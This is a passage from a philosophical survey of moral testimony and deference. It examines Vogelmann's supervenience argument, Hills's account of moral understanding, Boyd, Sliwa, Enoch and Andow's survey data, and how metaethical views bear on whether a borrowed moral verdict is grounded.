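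Vogelmann could answer that David doesn't need to do this, because he can reach the same verdict from (i)–(iii). This is true of Eleanor, who matches Joseph in every relevant way. But suppose David next meets Miriam, who is just as willing to help others at her own expense and cares just as much about them. Joseph is rich and charming, but Miriam is poor and brusque. If David knew only that Joseph was charitable, he couldn't tell whether wealth or charm was part of what made him so. Because he also knows r, he can disregard both and conclude that Miriam is probably charitable. He has formed a new moral belief using a reason that he accepted on trust and still doesn't understand.

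The best reply comes from Jones and Schroeter. They observe that people who rely on someone else's authority for a reason can't correctly decide similar cases that differ somewhat, and must keep asking their informants. David doesn't see how r supports the verdict, so he may not know what could defeat it. For example, Miriam may be so brusque that she humiliates the people she helps, and David may be unable to tell whether this matters.

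This reply shows that David will make mistakes that a person with more understanding would avoid, but not that r is idle. The Doxastic Relevance Constraint requires only that a way of reasoning play a part in determining someone's convictions, and even a fallible inference can do that. In any case, David must already know something about possible defeaters to be confident that Eleanor matches Joseph in every relevant way. Vogelmann mentions Eleanor's respect for the people she helps and her lack of interest in prestige. If David can recognise that these matter, he can look for them in Miriam, and if he can't, it is unclear what entitles him to premise (ii).

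Vogelmann could instead insist that the inference about Miriam is different because it produces a new verdict, whereas (i')–(iv') only adds a reason to a verdict David already accepts. But in both cases David relies on the same general habit of assuming that whatever makes one person charitable makes another charitable too unless something interferes. A cashier who adds up a bill whose total she already knows learns nothing, but that doesn't make her ability to add useless. Cases like Miriam's allow a naturalist to require every competent judge to have the general habit. If they all have it, premise 8 no longer follows, since anyone in David's position would be disposed to conclude that Eleanor is charitable because of r.

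### Does David know what "charitable" means?

Helping people in need at one's own expense, out of concern for them, is close to the definition of being charitable. If David knows that Joseph does this and still can't see what it has to do with charity, he probably lacks the concept. He is like someone who accepts that Tom is a bachelor because Tom is an unmarried man, but finds the connection mysterious. David may have good reason to think the sentence "Joseph is charitable" is true, but he doesn't fully grasp what it means. His problem would then be that he lacks the concept, not that he relies on testimony. If he does have the concept, he presumably sees the connection, so he isn't outsourcing his judgment.

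The example may not involve a moral judgment. Zangwill regards "kind" as a purely psychological description, and "charitable" could be one too. He grants that it is difficult to say what makes a person kind, but thinks the difficulty is psychological, like the difficulty of saying what makes it the case that someone believes something. On this view, David has taken someone's word about Joseph's psychology, and hardly anyone would object to that.

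Philosophers who disagree with Zangwill usually count "charitable" as a thick term. But Jones and Schroeter note that thick terms weaken the intuition against moral testimony. Accepting on someone's word that an act is wrong because it is unjust is much less clearly a problem than accepting only that it is wrong. So charity is a poor test case on this view as well.

Vogelmann can avoid these problems by choosing another example. Suppose Sofia tells John that he may go to the cinema because he already gives a fair share of his income to charity. John knows what it means for an act to be permissible, but he may see no connection between his giving and the permissibility of his trip, since the hungry man has received none of that money. If John considers a trip that matches his own in every respect, the argument can proceed as before.

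But the previous objection still applies to the new example. If John's donations make it permissible to spend the price of a cinema ticket on himself, they presumably make it permissible to spend half as much on a coffee. John can work this out without understanding why his donations matter. He has again used Sofia's reason to reach a new verdict, so the reason isn't idle.

It may also be rare for someone to have no grasp of the reason. Jones and Schroeter point out that people can depend on an authority to different degrees. Experts who testify in court partly explain how the evidence supports their conclusions, and a layperson can follow some of the explanation and trust them about the rest. Similarly, a union member may see that solidarity counts in favour of a strike but rely on a colleague's word that it outweighs the hardship to the strikers' families. Vogelmann's ban covers only convictions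 based solely on someone else's opinion, so it may not apply to her.

### What Sarah may leave unsaid

Vogelmann allows Sarah to continue judging the two thefts differently as long as she admits that there is some non-moral difference between them, even if she can't identify it. So Sarah only has to meet the existence demand. David can meet it too, because he believes that something about Joseph makes him charitable and that the same thing makes Eleanor charitable. It isn't obvious why he should have to reach (iv') as well.

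Vogelmann answers that David, unlike Sarah, has a belief about the reason, which he must extend to Eleanor. But Sarah asserts a moral difference while denying that anything explains it. David would make a comparable mistake only if he said that Joseph is charitable because of r and that Eleanor matches him completely, but denied that she is charitable because of r. If he has never considered why Eleanor is charitable, he has merely failed to draw an inference.

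Zangwill compares the norms of moral thought to the transitivity of temporal relations, to which everyone who thinks about time is committed, although people sometimes violate it. Someone may know that the call came before lunch and that lunch came before the meeting without concluding that the call came before the meeting, and still be competent to think about time. If the Supervenience Constraint works similarly, competent judges are subject to it but do not always comply with it. Premise 3 would then be too strong, and the lapse in premise 8 would not produce a contradiction.

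A better defence of the argument would appeal to the judges' dispositions. Although Sarah can't name the difference between the thefts, she may still be responding to it, as naturalists think people often do when they make moral judgments. David isn't responding to r in this way, because he judges that Joseph is charitable only on his informant's word. This version of the argument requires judges' own moral sensibility to respond to the relevant features, even if they can't name them.

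This version doesn't depend on whether (i')–(iv') is idle, but it needs a new premise that naturalists have no obvious reason to accept. Naturalists want moral judgments to track natural properties. If David's informant responds reliably to features like r, David can track them too by believing her, just as Peter tracks the weather by believing the forecasters. David's judgment depends on someone's moral sensibility, which can be his informant's.

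The Doxastic Relevance Constraint also creates a problem for premise 5. Vogelmann needs competence to require that David acknowledge why Eleanor is charitable. But Vogelmann also claims that the reasoning by which David could come to acknowledge this makes no difference to David's moral convictions. A naturalist could conclude that competence requires like verdicts in like cases but does not require judges to carry reasons over from case to case. Sarah's example supports this weaker requirement equally well, since the problem in her case is that her verdicts differ.

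Vogelmann could respond that the two requirements normally go together, because when people judge for themselves, the same disposition responds to the reason and produces the verdict. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that a person who meets only the requirement about verdicts is morally incompetent.

### Two kinds of ground again

In the first part of his Supervenience Constraint, Vogelmann requires moral judgments to be "grounded on non-moral considerations" about whatever people are judging. If "grounded" refers to the ground of the belief, John violates this requirement, since his evidence is a fact about Sofia and not about the cinema trip. David's case would then be unnecessary, because the constraint would already assume the ban that Vogelmann wants to prove. Sarah's case, which has nothing to do with testimony, wouldn't support this reading. If "grounded" refers to the ground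 of the fact, John meets the requirement, because he accepts that some non-moral feature of the trip makes it permissible.

The same ambiguity affects David's case. The constraint requires judgments about exactly similar cases to rest on equivalent reasons. If these reasons are what makes Joseph and Eleanor charitable, David can agree that the reasons are the same. If they are his evidence, they differ, because he learned about Joseph from someone else and reached his verdict on Eleanor by comparison. But the evidence doesn't have to be the same for the cases to be alike. A doctor might diagnose one patient with a blood test, then infer from matching symptoms that the patient's brother has the same disease. Her evidence for the two diagnoses differs, but the cause of the illness is the same.

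Lee and colleagues imagine a woman whose only reason for thinking euthanasia is sometimes permissible is that her partner thinks so. Her judgment doesn't respond to the features that make euthanasia permissible. Lee and colleagues treat complaints about such judgments as appeals to an additional norm of moral judgment, such as a requirement to understand the relevant reasons. That norm may be a good one, but it doesn't follow from supervenience.

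Vogelmann's best reply is that the two kinds of ground coincide when people make moral judgments for themselves. They believe Joseph is charitable because of the same features that make him charitable. Perhaps to respect supervenience is just to base a judgment on the features that make it true.

But non-moral facts also supervene on other facts, and supervenience doesn't require our beliefs about them to respond directly to those underlying facts. Peter's belief about tomorrow's weather responds to the forecast rather than to the atmosphere, and that doesn't make it defective. To show that John must meet a condition that Peter needn't, we would need a further premise about morality.

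## If testimony can give moral knowledge, what does the borrowed verdict lack?

To supply that premise, a critic of moral deference could argue that testimony doesn't justify moral beliefs in the way it justifies beliefs about the weather. Or he could grant that John knows he may go to the cinema, but argue that morality requires more than knowledge. Recent critics have mostly made the second argument, partly because it is hard to explain why testimony should fail to pass on moral knowledge.

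### Borrowed moral knowledge

Karen Jones defended moral knowledge by testimony in 1999 with an example that Wiland (1999) retells in a review of her paper. A man has lived for two years in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. Several times, women in the house reject male applicants as sexist. The man also opposes sexism, but he is bad at recognising all but the most obvious cases, and he often can't see why the women's reasons count as evidence. He thinks it would be irresponsible just to trust them, comes to see the decisions as unjust, and moves out. Jones thinks he should have believed the women and so borrowed moral knowledge from them.

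Wiland doubts that this knowledge would be moral. The man presumably already thinks that treating people differently because of their sex is generally unjustified. If the women tell him that an applicant does this, he learns a non-moral fact and can condemn the applicant on his own principle. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, answers that almost all norms of interaction in our society depend on gender, so his general principle can't settle the case. The man needs help telling which differences in treatment are unjustified, which is a moral question. Her answer seems right, although the man's deference may be easier to accept because "sexist" is a thick term.

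Wiland also thinks moral advice matters more than moral testimony. Someone who takes advice lets another person decide what he will do, whereas the man could have believed the women and still moved out. Jones replies that the man left only because he thought the decisions were unjust, so believing the women would have made him stay. She considers advice a kind of testimony that usually requires the adviser to know the other person well. Sofia's answer to John is advice in this sense because it depends on his circumstances. The women, by contrast, could have testified about an applicant to someone they hardly knew.

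In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) defends the No Difference Thesis, according to which moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit warrant (roughly, whatever makes a belief justified). McShane mainly argues that all the major theories of testimony support the thesis. Reductionists think a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker, and Sofia's record gives John some. Non-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like perception, which a hearer may trust unless there is reason for doubt, and John has no reason to doubt Sofia. He therefore seems to be justified on either kind of theory.

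An opponent could reply that moral knowledge has some special feature that prevents people from passing it on. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several suggestions and finds none of them convincing, although she is herself a critic of deference:

- Moral knowledge might be know-how, like knowing how to swim, which is hard to learn from an explanation. Some of it is, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising. But people can also know that they should be kind, and they can learn this by being told.
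- Perhaps nobody can know a moral claim without understanding it, or understand it without knowing why it is true. Hills points out that someone can understand the claim "that remark was unkind" without knowing what made the remark unkind.
- Moral experts may be hard to identify, as Driver argued. But a hearer needs only someone who is right about the question at hand.

The difficulty of finding experts may explain some of the suspicion of moral testimony. But it doesn't explain why people think it important to work out moral questions for themselves, since they could be just as unreliable as their advisers.

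### Could all moral justification start with testimony?

Erich Matthew Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, sets out a far more ambitious view of testimony, testimonial foundationalism, which combines two theses. The first is that someone's statement that an act is wrong directly justifies a hearer in believing it, unless there is reason for doubt. The second is that nothing else, including intuition and perception, provides basic justification for moral beliefs. He argues only that the view deserves serious attention, not that it is true.

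He supports the first thesis with the example of a young child whose teacher says that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. The child seems justified in believing this, despite having no evidence about the teacher's reliability. Jones sees no reason to treat moral testimony differently.

One of his arguments for the second thesis is that there are no moral prodigies. Mathematics has had prodigies such as Srinivasa Ramanujan and Terence Tao. If people discovered moral truths by intuition, as some philosophers think they discover mathematical ones, we might expect a few young children to make important contributions to ethics. But no child has written anything like Kant's *Groundwork*, and adults don't ask children for moral advice. Testimonial foundationalism predicts this, because it holds that children need other people to tell them what is right. Other theories, such as Hills's,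 could predict it too. She thinks moral understanding requires practice, and a ten-year-old has had little practice with the problems of working life, marriage or debt.

The obvious objection concerns the first person to give moral testimony. Jones imagines this person, Ugg, telling Grugg that harming fellow cave dwellers is wrong. No one has told Ugg this, so according to the theory his own belief is unjustified, and it is unclear how his testimony could justify Grugg's belief.

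Jones answers with two cases from Jennifer Lackey. In one, a creationist teacher presents the evidence for evolution well without believing the theory, and her students come to know that it is true. In the other, a hospital wrongly tells Hans that his surgery will make him hallucinate trees. He then sees a real tree and tells Bruno, who hasn't heard about the surgery. Hans has lost his justification for believing in the tree, but Bruno seems to know that it is there. Jones concludes that speakers can give hearers justification that the speakers themselves lack, and that Ugg only needs to be reliable.

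These cases don't fully support Jones's conclusion, though. The teacher passes on what biologists discovered, and Hans did see the tree, but Ugg's claim has no similar source. Jones replies that every theory of moral knowledge has to explain why people's moral beliefs are reliable, and that he can adopt any explanation that succeeds. But Ugg is reliable only if his verdicts vary with things like who was hurt and why. Testimony might therefore supply all the justification for moral beliefs, but it couldn't by itself explain why the verdicts match the facts.

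Jones also considers a problem he calls justification laundering. Suppose John tells a friend, without any justification, that he may go to the cinema. If the friend later repeats this to him, John seems to gain justification from his own unfounded remark. Jones points out that rivals to testimonial foundationalism have similar problems. For example, if justification requires only that a person's beliefs cohere, someone could gain it by dropping an inconsistent belief at random. This comparison doesn't solve the laundering problem.

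The more modest claim that John can learn from Sofia doesn't depend on any of this. She may have reached her view by thinking about the money and the man, and passed on knowledge she gained without testimony.

### Acting from one's own grasp of the reasons

Philip Nickel argues that John would still lack something even if he knew he was permitted to go. Boyd (2019) explains in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that Nickel's 2001 recognition requirement demands that people act from a recognition of what morality requires. Nickel thinks they can do this only if they understand the moral claims they act on. Understanding a claim involves being able to give reasons for it, judge whether someone else is justified in making it, apply it in appropriate circumstances, connect it with other beliefs, and act on it when appropriate. John can act on Sofia's verdict, but he can't give any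 reason for it except her opinion.

Robert Hopkins makes a stronger demand. In a 2007 passage that Boyd quotes, he writes that even if testimony can make moral knowledge available, "one should not exploit that resource." On his view, John has a right to a moral belief only if he grasps for himself the reasons it is true. Hills notes that Hopkins regards this requirement as moral rather than evidential.

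A norm against using moral knowledge gained from testimony could require someone to ignore good evidence that he is about to act wrongly, which would be a strange thing for morality to require. Suppose Sofia had told John that the trip was wrong, and that he could know this from her testimony. If he may not use that knowledge, he has to deliberate as though he were still undecided, and he might then decide to go.

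### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills developed the fullest account of moral understanding in 2009 and summarised it in her 2013 article. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. To understand why p, someone must believe that p and that q is why p. In suitable circumstances, they must also be able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
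3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
4. draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
5. give q as the explanation when told that p
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′

The fourth ability is the practical side of the supervenience requirement. The consistency demand, that V(x) = V(y) if N(x) = N(y), helps John only with exact duplicates. But suppose he can identify R(x), the set of features in N(x) that actually affect the verdict, including the absence of anything that would defeat it. He can then use a more practical rule:

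If R(x) = R(y), then V(x) = V(y).

With this rule, he can treat a film and a concert alike if none of the differences between them belongs to R. The sixth ability lets him reason in the other direction. If one trip is permissible and another isn't, supervenience guarantees that they differ in some non-moral feature, and someone with this ability can find the one that matters. If John has only Sofia's verdict, he can accept the rule but can't use it, because he doesn't know what R contains.

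Supervenience does not require anyone to have these abilities. They also go beyond it, since q′ only has to be similar to q. If John gives slightly less to charity next year, R will have changed, and the rule won't determine whether the verdict changes too, so he will have to judge whether he still gives enough.

Hills thinks moral understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases. It also lets them act for the reasons that make an act right, which gives their actions moral worth. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but she thinks his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

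Hills reports that Julia Markovits disagrees. When a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the patient has a good reason to take it. If he takes it for that reason and has good motives, he seems to act for the right reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish the patient's action from that of the doctor, who has the expertise. But Markovits could say that both deserve credit, though the doctor deserves more. The patient has shown good sense in choosing whom to trust.

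### From a bare verdict to understanding

Boyd challenges the assumption that people can't gain understanding from testimony. In his example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. He doesn't know that cuttlefish are intelligent, and he orders one in a restaurant. His sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat cuttlefish because they are really smart. Sascha connects this to reasons he already has and immediately understands why he shouldn't eat them. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative because the hearer's own beliefs play a significant part in justifying the new one.

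Suppose instead that Sascha has never thought about the ethics of eating animals, and Audrey says only that he shouldn't eat cuttlefish. He trusts her and orders something else. A week later, he sees octopus and oysters on a menu. Both are molluscs, like cuttlefish, but he has no idea whether Audrey's verdict applies to either.

Audrey then tells him that eating cuttlefish is wrong because they are intelligent. Sascha believes her, but doesn't see why an animal's intelligence should matter. He is now in the same position as David, who accepted a reason for calling Joseph charitable without seeing how it supported the verdict. If Sascha learns that octopuses are intelligent and oysters aren't, he can conclude that he probably shouldn't eat octopus, while oysters may be fine. This is a limited form of Hills's fourth ability. But if he found a cuttlefish that had died naturally, or were shipwrecked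 with nothing else to eat, he couldn't tell whether the animal's intelligence still counted against eating it.

Finally, Sascha comes to see that a cuttlefish's life is worth more than the pleasure of a meal. He can now work out that eating one that died naturally takes no life, and that a starving person needs the meal for much more than pleasure. He can also explain why these cases differ from the one in the restaurant. His verdict on the original meal hasn't changed, but he can now judge many cases that he couldn't before.

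In Boyd's original version, it is doubtful whether Sascha relies on Audrey for anything moral. If she had said only that cuttlefish are intelligent, he could have drawn the moral conclusion himself. Boyd replies that she does make a moral claim and uses the factual one only to support it, but Sascha doesn't seem to need her moral claim.

In a better example from Boyd, a girl knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her sister, but has never considered that her brother might suffer too. After she hits him, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. The mother is telling her that the two cases are morally alike, and the girl can then apply the reason she already understands.

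Boyd argues that the mother's testimony helps justify the girl's new understanding and doesn't merely cause it. If the girl stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would give up the belief about her brother and so lose the understanding. He contrasts her with a logic student whose professor suggests trying a proof by contradiction. Once the student has found the proof, she no longer needs to trust the professor. But the girl might come to see for herself that hitting her brother hurts him, and then she wouldn't need to trust her mother either. *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (Hills 2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives a learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. If the girl no longer needed her mother's word, she would presumably have first-hand knowledge.

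### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Paulina Sliwa doubts that moral deference needs a special explanation, and concludes in a 2012 paper that moral testimony is no more problematic than other testimony. The paper includes the case of a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she defers to a trustworthy friend who says that eating meat is wrong. Readers may dislike her unwillingness to think, but they would presumably dislike it just as much if she carried on eating meat out of habit.

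In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. For example, someone who has been humiliated may recognise humiliation in situations where others miss it, even if she can't explain it any better than they can.

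On Sliwa's view, a person who understands why eating meat is wrong simply knows more than someone who knows only that it is wrong. A friend could therefore supply the missing reasons. But Andreas Mogensen, whom Boyd quotes, imagines a woman who accepts on her friend's word both that a war is unjust and why it is. Her dependence on her friend seems no less problematic than if she had deferred only about whether the war is unjust. If she understands why the war is unjust, a lack of understanding can't be what troubles people about moral deference.

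Sliwa can accept this, since she doesn't think deference is a problem in itself. Hills can reply that the woman doesn't yet understand, because she may be unable to use the reasons in other cases. Boyd would say the woman's own beliefs have contributed too little. All three agree that she may have learned something true and important, but they disagree about what else she needs.

### Seeing what a wrong implies

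Someone who understands why an act is wrong may still lack something important. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need, then sharply raise its price. He knows this would be wrong and can explain why: he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't regard this as a reason against the plan. He thinks he should do whatever makes the most money, so he goes ahead.

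Dishaw argues that the manager doesn't just lack concern but also fails to understand something, and compares him with a second manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to temptation. The second manager fails only in his motivation. The original manager never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, so he also fails to understand how the wrongness of the plan bears on what he should do. Hills's six abilities don't include this kind of understanding, although Nickel's list does mention acting on a moral claim.

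Moral deference looks better by this standard. Suppose a new employee at the fund can't explain why raising the price would be wrong, but believes a colleague who tells her it would be, and refuses to help for that reason. She understands less than the manager about why the plan is wrong, but she understands what its wrongness means for how she should act. John, too, knows that if Sofia had forbidden the trip, he should have stayed home.

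Dishaw's view also makes the grasp demand easier to meet. Someone can understand how a promise bears on what to do without being able to explain why promises create reasons. It is enough to regard the promise as important and tend to use it correctly when deciding what to do. Similarly, John might correctly take his charitable giving into account when thinking about other evenings out, even without a theory of why it matters. But he would have to know that it is relevant, and he doesn't learn that from Sofia's bare verdict.

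### Good character and the risk of doing wrong

Robert Howell locates the problem in the person who defers rather than in the belief. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as easily as a map gives directions, and he thinks something is wrong with using it even if it is accurate (2014, quoted by Andow). Hills explains that, for Howell, virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. Someone who learns from testimony that she should give money to the needy may know that this is right but feel no desire to do it. She may not "just see" that it is right, as other people do, and the belief may be isolated from her other moral beliefs.

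Hills replies that none of these problems is unique to testimony. Someone can find it obvious that she should help the needy and still not care very much, and her intuition about stem cell research may be unconnected to anything else she believes. Testimony can also be a first step towards virtue, if her feelings and other beliefs later come to fit what she has learned. Howell's argument seems strongest against someone who uses the app for years without her feelings and other beliefs ever changing in this way.

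David Enoch's 2014 argument gives people a reason to defer before they reach this ideal. If someone is unsure what is right and knows a more reliable judge, relying on his own opinion increases the risk that he will wrong somebody. Suppose John would answer questions like this one correctly six times out of ten, and Sofia nine times out of ten. Over ten such questions, he would make four mistakes by refusing to defer instead of one, and people like the homeless man might be harmed as a result. John could develop his moral understanding in other ways that don't expose them to this risk.

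According to Boyd, Enoch also thinks that acting on advice can have moral worth, because seeking advice may be the best thing an uncertain person can do. Boyd is sympathetic to Knut Skarsaune's reply that testimony then justifies the action only as a means of getting it right. But a critic can accept the argument from risk without settling this dispute, because John may be right to follow Sofia even if his action would be more admirable if he understood the reasons himself.

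Hills allows that while some people should practise using their own moral judgment, others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Similarly, a temperate person might drink one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should perhaps not try.

### A missing ground or a missing virtue?

On Vogelmann's account, John's verdict is ungrounded because Sofia's opinion can't be his reason for it. The verdict is also ungrounded on the epistemic pessimism that McShane attacks, if that view implies that her testimony gives him no warrant at all. Other philosophers think that testimony can convey some justification but that knowledge requires more. Andow attributes such a view to Sarah McGrath, on which someone without the right connection to virtue doesn't really know the moral claim.

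Hopkins's view is harder to classify. He thinks John can have a good ground for his belief but no right to rely on it, because of a moral norm and not because of any weakness in Sofia's testimony. John's belief is then improper but not groundless.

Nickel, Hills and Howell can accept that the verdict has a ground. They object that John lacks understanding, moral worth or an integrated character, and he could lack all of these despite having excellent evidence. Boyd leaves open whether anything is wrong with purely deferential testimony. On Sliwa's view, being about morality doesn't by itself make John's belief inferior.

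It also doesn't follow that John should ignore Sofia. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, because it provides knowledge without understanding. But the post questions whether this makes relying on testimony bad, and whether people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. John would have neither knowledge nor understanding if he ignored Sofia, and he can believe her now and still ask for her reasons later.

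### What Andow's participants thought

Ordinary people's suspicion of moral testimony could come from doubt that it provides knowledge, or from a feeling that people should think for themselves. Andow tried to separate judgments about knowledge from judgments about legitimacy. He recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in October 2016 and analysed answers from the 301 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. He randomly assigned each participant to questions about whether a painting was large, whether an action was immoral, or whether a painting was beautiful.

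Participants considered forming an opinion based solely on what a friend said or solely on firsthand experience. They rated how legitimate this would be, and whether it would give them knowledge. The scales ran from −100 to 100, and the mean ratings were:

| Question | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legitimate to rely on firsthand experience? | 46.8 | 30.9 | 56.1 |
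| Legitimate to rely on a friend? | −1.4 | −31.6 | −48.4 |
| Knowledge from firsthand experience? | 45.9 | 37.2 | 52.7 |
| Knowledge from a friend? | 46.9 | −22.0 | −38.1 |

Participants thought a friend's word provided knowledge of a painting's size about as well as firsthand experience did. Knowledge ratings for the morality of an action were about 59 points lower when the source was a friend rather than firsthand experience, and this difference between size and morality was statistically significant. Legitimacy ratings fell by about 48 points for size and 63 for morality, but the difference between these drops was not significant (p = .13).

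Andow sees these results as a challenge to philosophers who think that moral testimony provides knowledge but not understanding, because participants seemed reluctant to accept that it provides even knowledge. He adds that they may not have distinguished between the two, and the survey had no separate question about understanding. It also referred only to "a friend", without describing the friend's moral judgment. Participants might have been more willing to trust someone with Sofia's record.

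Andow then examined whether beliefs about disagreement and deception could explain why participants considered it less legitimate to rely on a friend about morality than about size. Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of this difference, and perceived deception for about 35%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added. Neither factor significantly explained the difference in knowledge ratings.

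The survey provided no evidence that people distrust moral testimony because they think there are no moral facts. Participants asked about morality were more inclined to say there was a fact of the matter than those asked about size. But the moral question was whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and the size question was whether the Empire State Building is large. Andow suspects these examples made morality seem unusually objective and size unusually subjective.

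## Does the answer depend on what moral judgments are?

Philosophers have often connected the trustworthiness of moral testimony with the existence of moral facts, but Andow's survey found no sign that ordinary people distrust moral testimony because they doubt that there are moral facts. If "you may go to the cinema" describes a fact, Sofia could know that fact and pass it on, as a forecaster does with tomorrow's weather. If it expresses an attitude, it is less clear what she would be passing on. Each view of moral judgment also has its own explanation of why judges must respect supervenience, and one of these explanations might require more of John than the others.

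### If moral judgments report natural facts

Naturalists can explain supervenience most easily. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the heat in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, so two samples can't differ in heat without differing in that energy. If wrongness is likewise identical to some natural property, two acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in that property. So anyone who gives different verdicts on two acts with the same natural properties has made at least one false judgment, however she reached her verdicts.

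Vogelmann argues that naturalists face a dilemma. They must ban moral outsourcing, because someone who outsources a verdict could be a competent judge and still fail to apply the borrowed reason to a matching case. But their own account of moral facts makes such a ban baffling. Richard Boyd and David Brink, for instance, connect goodness with meeting human needs and with human flourishing, and some people are better than others at predicting how an action will affect these. If Sofia's predictions have always been more accurate than John's, he can surely rely on them, as Peter relies on the forecast. Vogelmann concludes that unless naturalists can explain the ban, there is good reason to reject naturalism, at least the reductive form, which holds that non-evaluative terms can describe every moral property.

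The dilemma arises only from the strong conclusion that a reliable judge's opinion can't ground a moral conviction at all. A moral norm against relying on other people would not create it, since such a norm is compatible with any view of what moral facts are.

David Copp's naturalist theory goes far in the other direction. For Copp, an action is morally correct if it is required by the code of rules that would best help the society meet its needs if people there generally accepted it. Few people have any such code in mind when they make moral judgments, but Copp is a reliabilist, so he thinks they can still have moral knowledge if their upbringing reliably leads them to true beliefs. John's habit of consulting Sofia could be another reliable process, because it ties his beliefs to hers, and her training ties hers to the facts. Copp finds it unsurprising that there are moral experts and that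 some people defer to them. He also thinks that complex sociological evidence could settle some moral questions, and most people would need an expert's help with those.

Vogelmann can agree that John has knowledge on these terms, just as he counts convictions people inherit in childhood as knowledge. But a reliabilist has no obvious motive to add that Sofia's excellent record can't be John's reason for believing her.

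Naturalists who accept the ban could try to explain it by pointing to moral disagreement. People can't outsource the belief that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, is true. Perhaps all moral claims are controversial in the same way. Vogelmann answers that pupils can take a teacher's word that the volume of a sphere is 4/3πr³, even though other questions in mathematics are unsettled. Similarly, there could be less controversial moral claims that people could outsource despite moral disagreement.

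He adds that naturalists expect moral disagreement to shrink. If a single natural property regulates how people use a moral word, as Boyd thinks, their verdicts should gradually converge. Jackson's theory relies on folk morality converging under critical reflection, and Copp's reliable mechanisms should have a similar effect. Disagreement might therefore explain why people shouldn't outsource moral judgments now, but it couldn't explain the permanent ban that Vogelmann's argument would establish.

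The Riemann hypothesis example also suggests a simpler diagnosis. A layperson can't learn from mathematicians that the hypothesis is true because none of them knows that it is. If someone proved it and other experts checked the proof, the layperson could take their word immediately. Controversy matters here as a sign that no reliable source is available, but Sofia's record suggests that John has one.

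Naturalists can also reject Vogelmann's argument by denying that competent judges must carry reasons as well as verdicts over to matching cases, or that the reasoning involved is useless. The dilemma gives them a further motive to do so. If plausible naturalist theories make moral outsourcing look ordinary, naturalists should suspect a false premise in any argument that rules it out. They can then say that John's verdict has the same kind of ground as Peter's.

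On this view, whether deference is pure or impure depends on what the hearer knows. Fletcher points out that when a clear-headed hedonistic utilitarian calls something wrong, a hearer who knows her theory can treat this as testimony about net pleasure. If John knew the correct naturalist theory and knew that Sofia applied it, her verdict would give him non-moral information, and hardly anyone would object to his trusting it. Because he doesn't know the theory, his deference is pure, although it concerns the same fact.

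### If moral facts are not natural facts

Non-naturalist realists believe in moral facts but think they differ in kind from natural ones, so they can't explain supervenience by identifying the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative explanation based on moral laws. Suppose Alice is in pain, and it is a fundamental law that pain makes a state bad. Her pain and the law together make her state bad. If all moral facts arise in this way, and the laws hold in every possible world, cases with the same non-moral features must also be morally alike. Critics ask why the laws hold, and whether this proposal just replaces one unexplained necessary connection with another.

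Judges can respect supervenience without answering that question. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, an infallible oracle announces that a supervenience thesis is true, but her testimony does not explain why it is true. Her listeners would still have an excellent reason to believe it. Sofia is not infallible, but her testimony could likewise give John a reason to believe that he may go, even if it doesn't explain why he may.

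If there are moral facts, however, it is puzzling that relying on her should seem odd. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath observes that people who defer purely treat someone else as a moral expert "in a strong sense", as Fletcher quotes her. She develops the difficulty for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Realists think that moral facts are neither trivial nor completely unknowable, so some people should know them better than others, and asking those people should be as ordinary as asking a geographer where Tartu is. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira reconstruct the puzzle as an argument against realism:

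1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

McGrath claims only that the oddness of moral deference casts some doubt on realism. She endorses one reply as the most promising, but she mainly wants to show how hard the puzzle is to solve.

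One could reject the first premise by saying that moral words are vague and that nobody can know where their boundaries lie. Davia and Palmira answer that some cases are clear, since torturing babies for fun is not a borderline case of a permissible act. But everybody knows that, so the example doesn't show that there are experts. A question like John's is a better test because it is neither obvious nor hopelessly vague, and Sofia has often been right about such questions when he was wrong.

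The second premise looks doubtful because deference can also seem suspicious outside morality, for instance about whether God exists or whether capital punishment deters crime. The suspicion does not seem to arise only because these claims, like many moral ones, are controversial. Davia and Palmira note that it would also be strange to rely on an expert to learn that torturing babies is wrong, which is uncontroversial. They tentatively suggest that deference becomes more suspicious the more central a subject is to a person's sense of identity. If so, the suspicion has little to do with whether there are facts about the subject.

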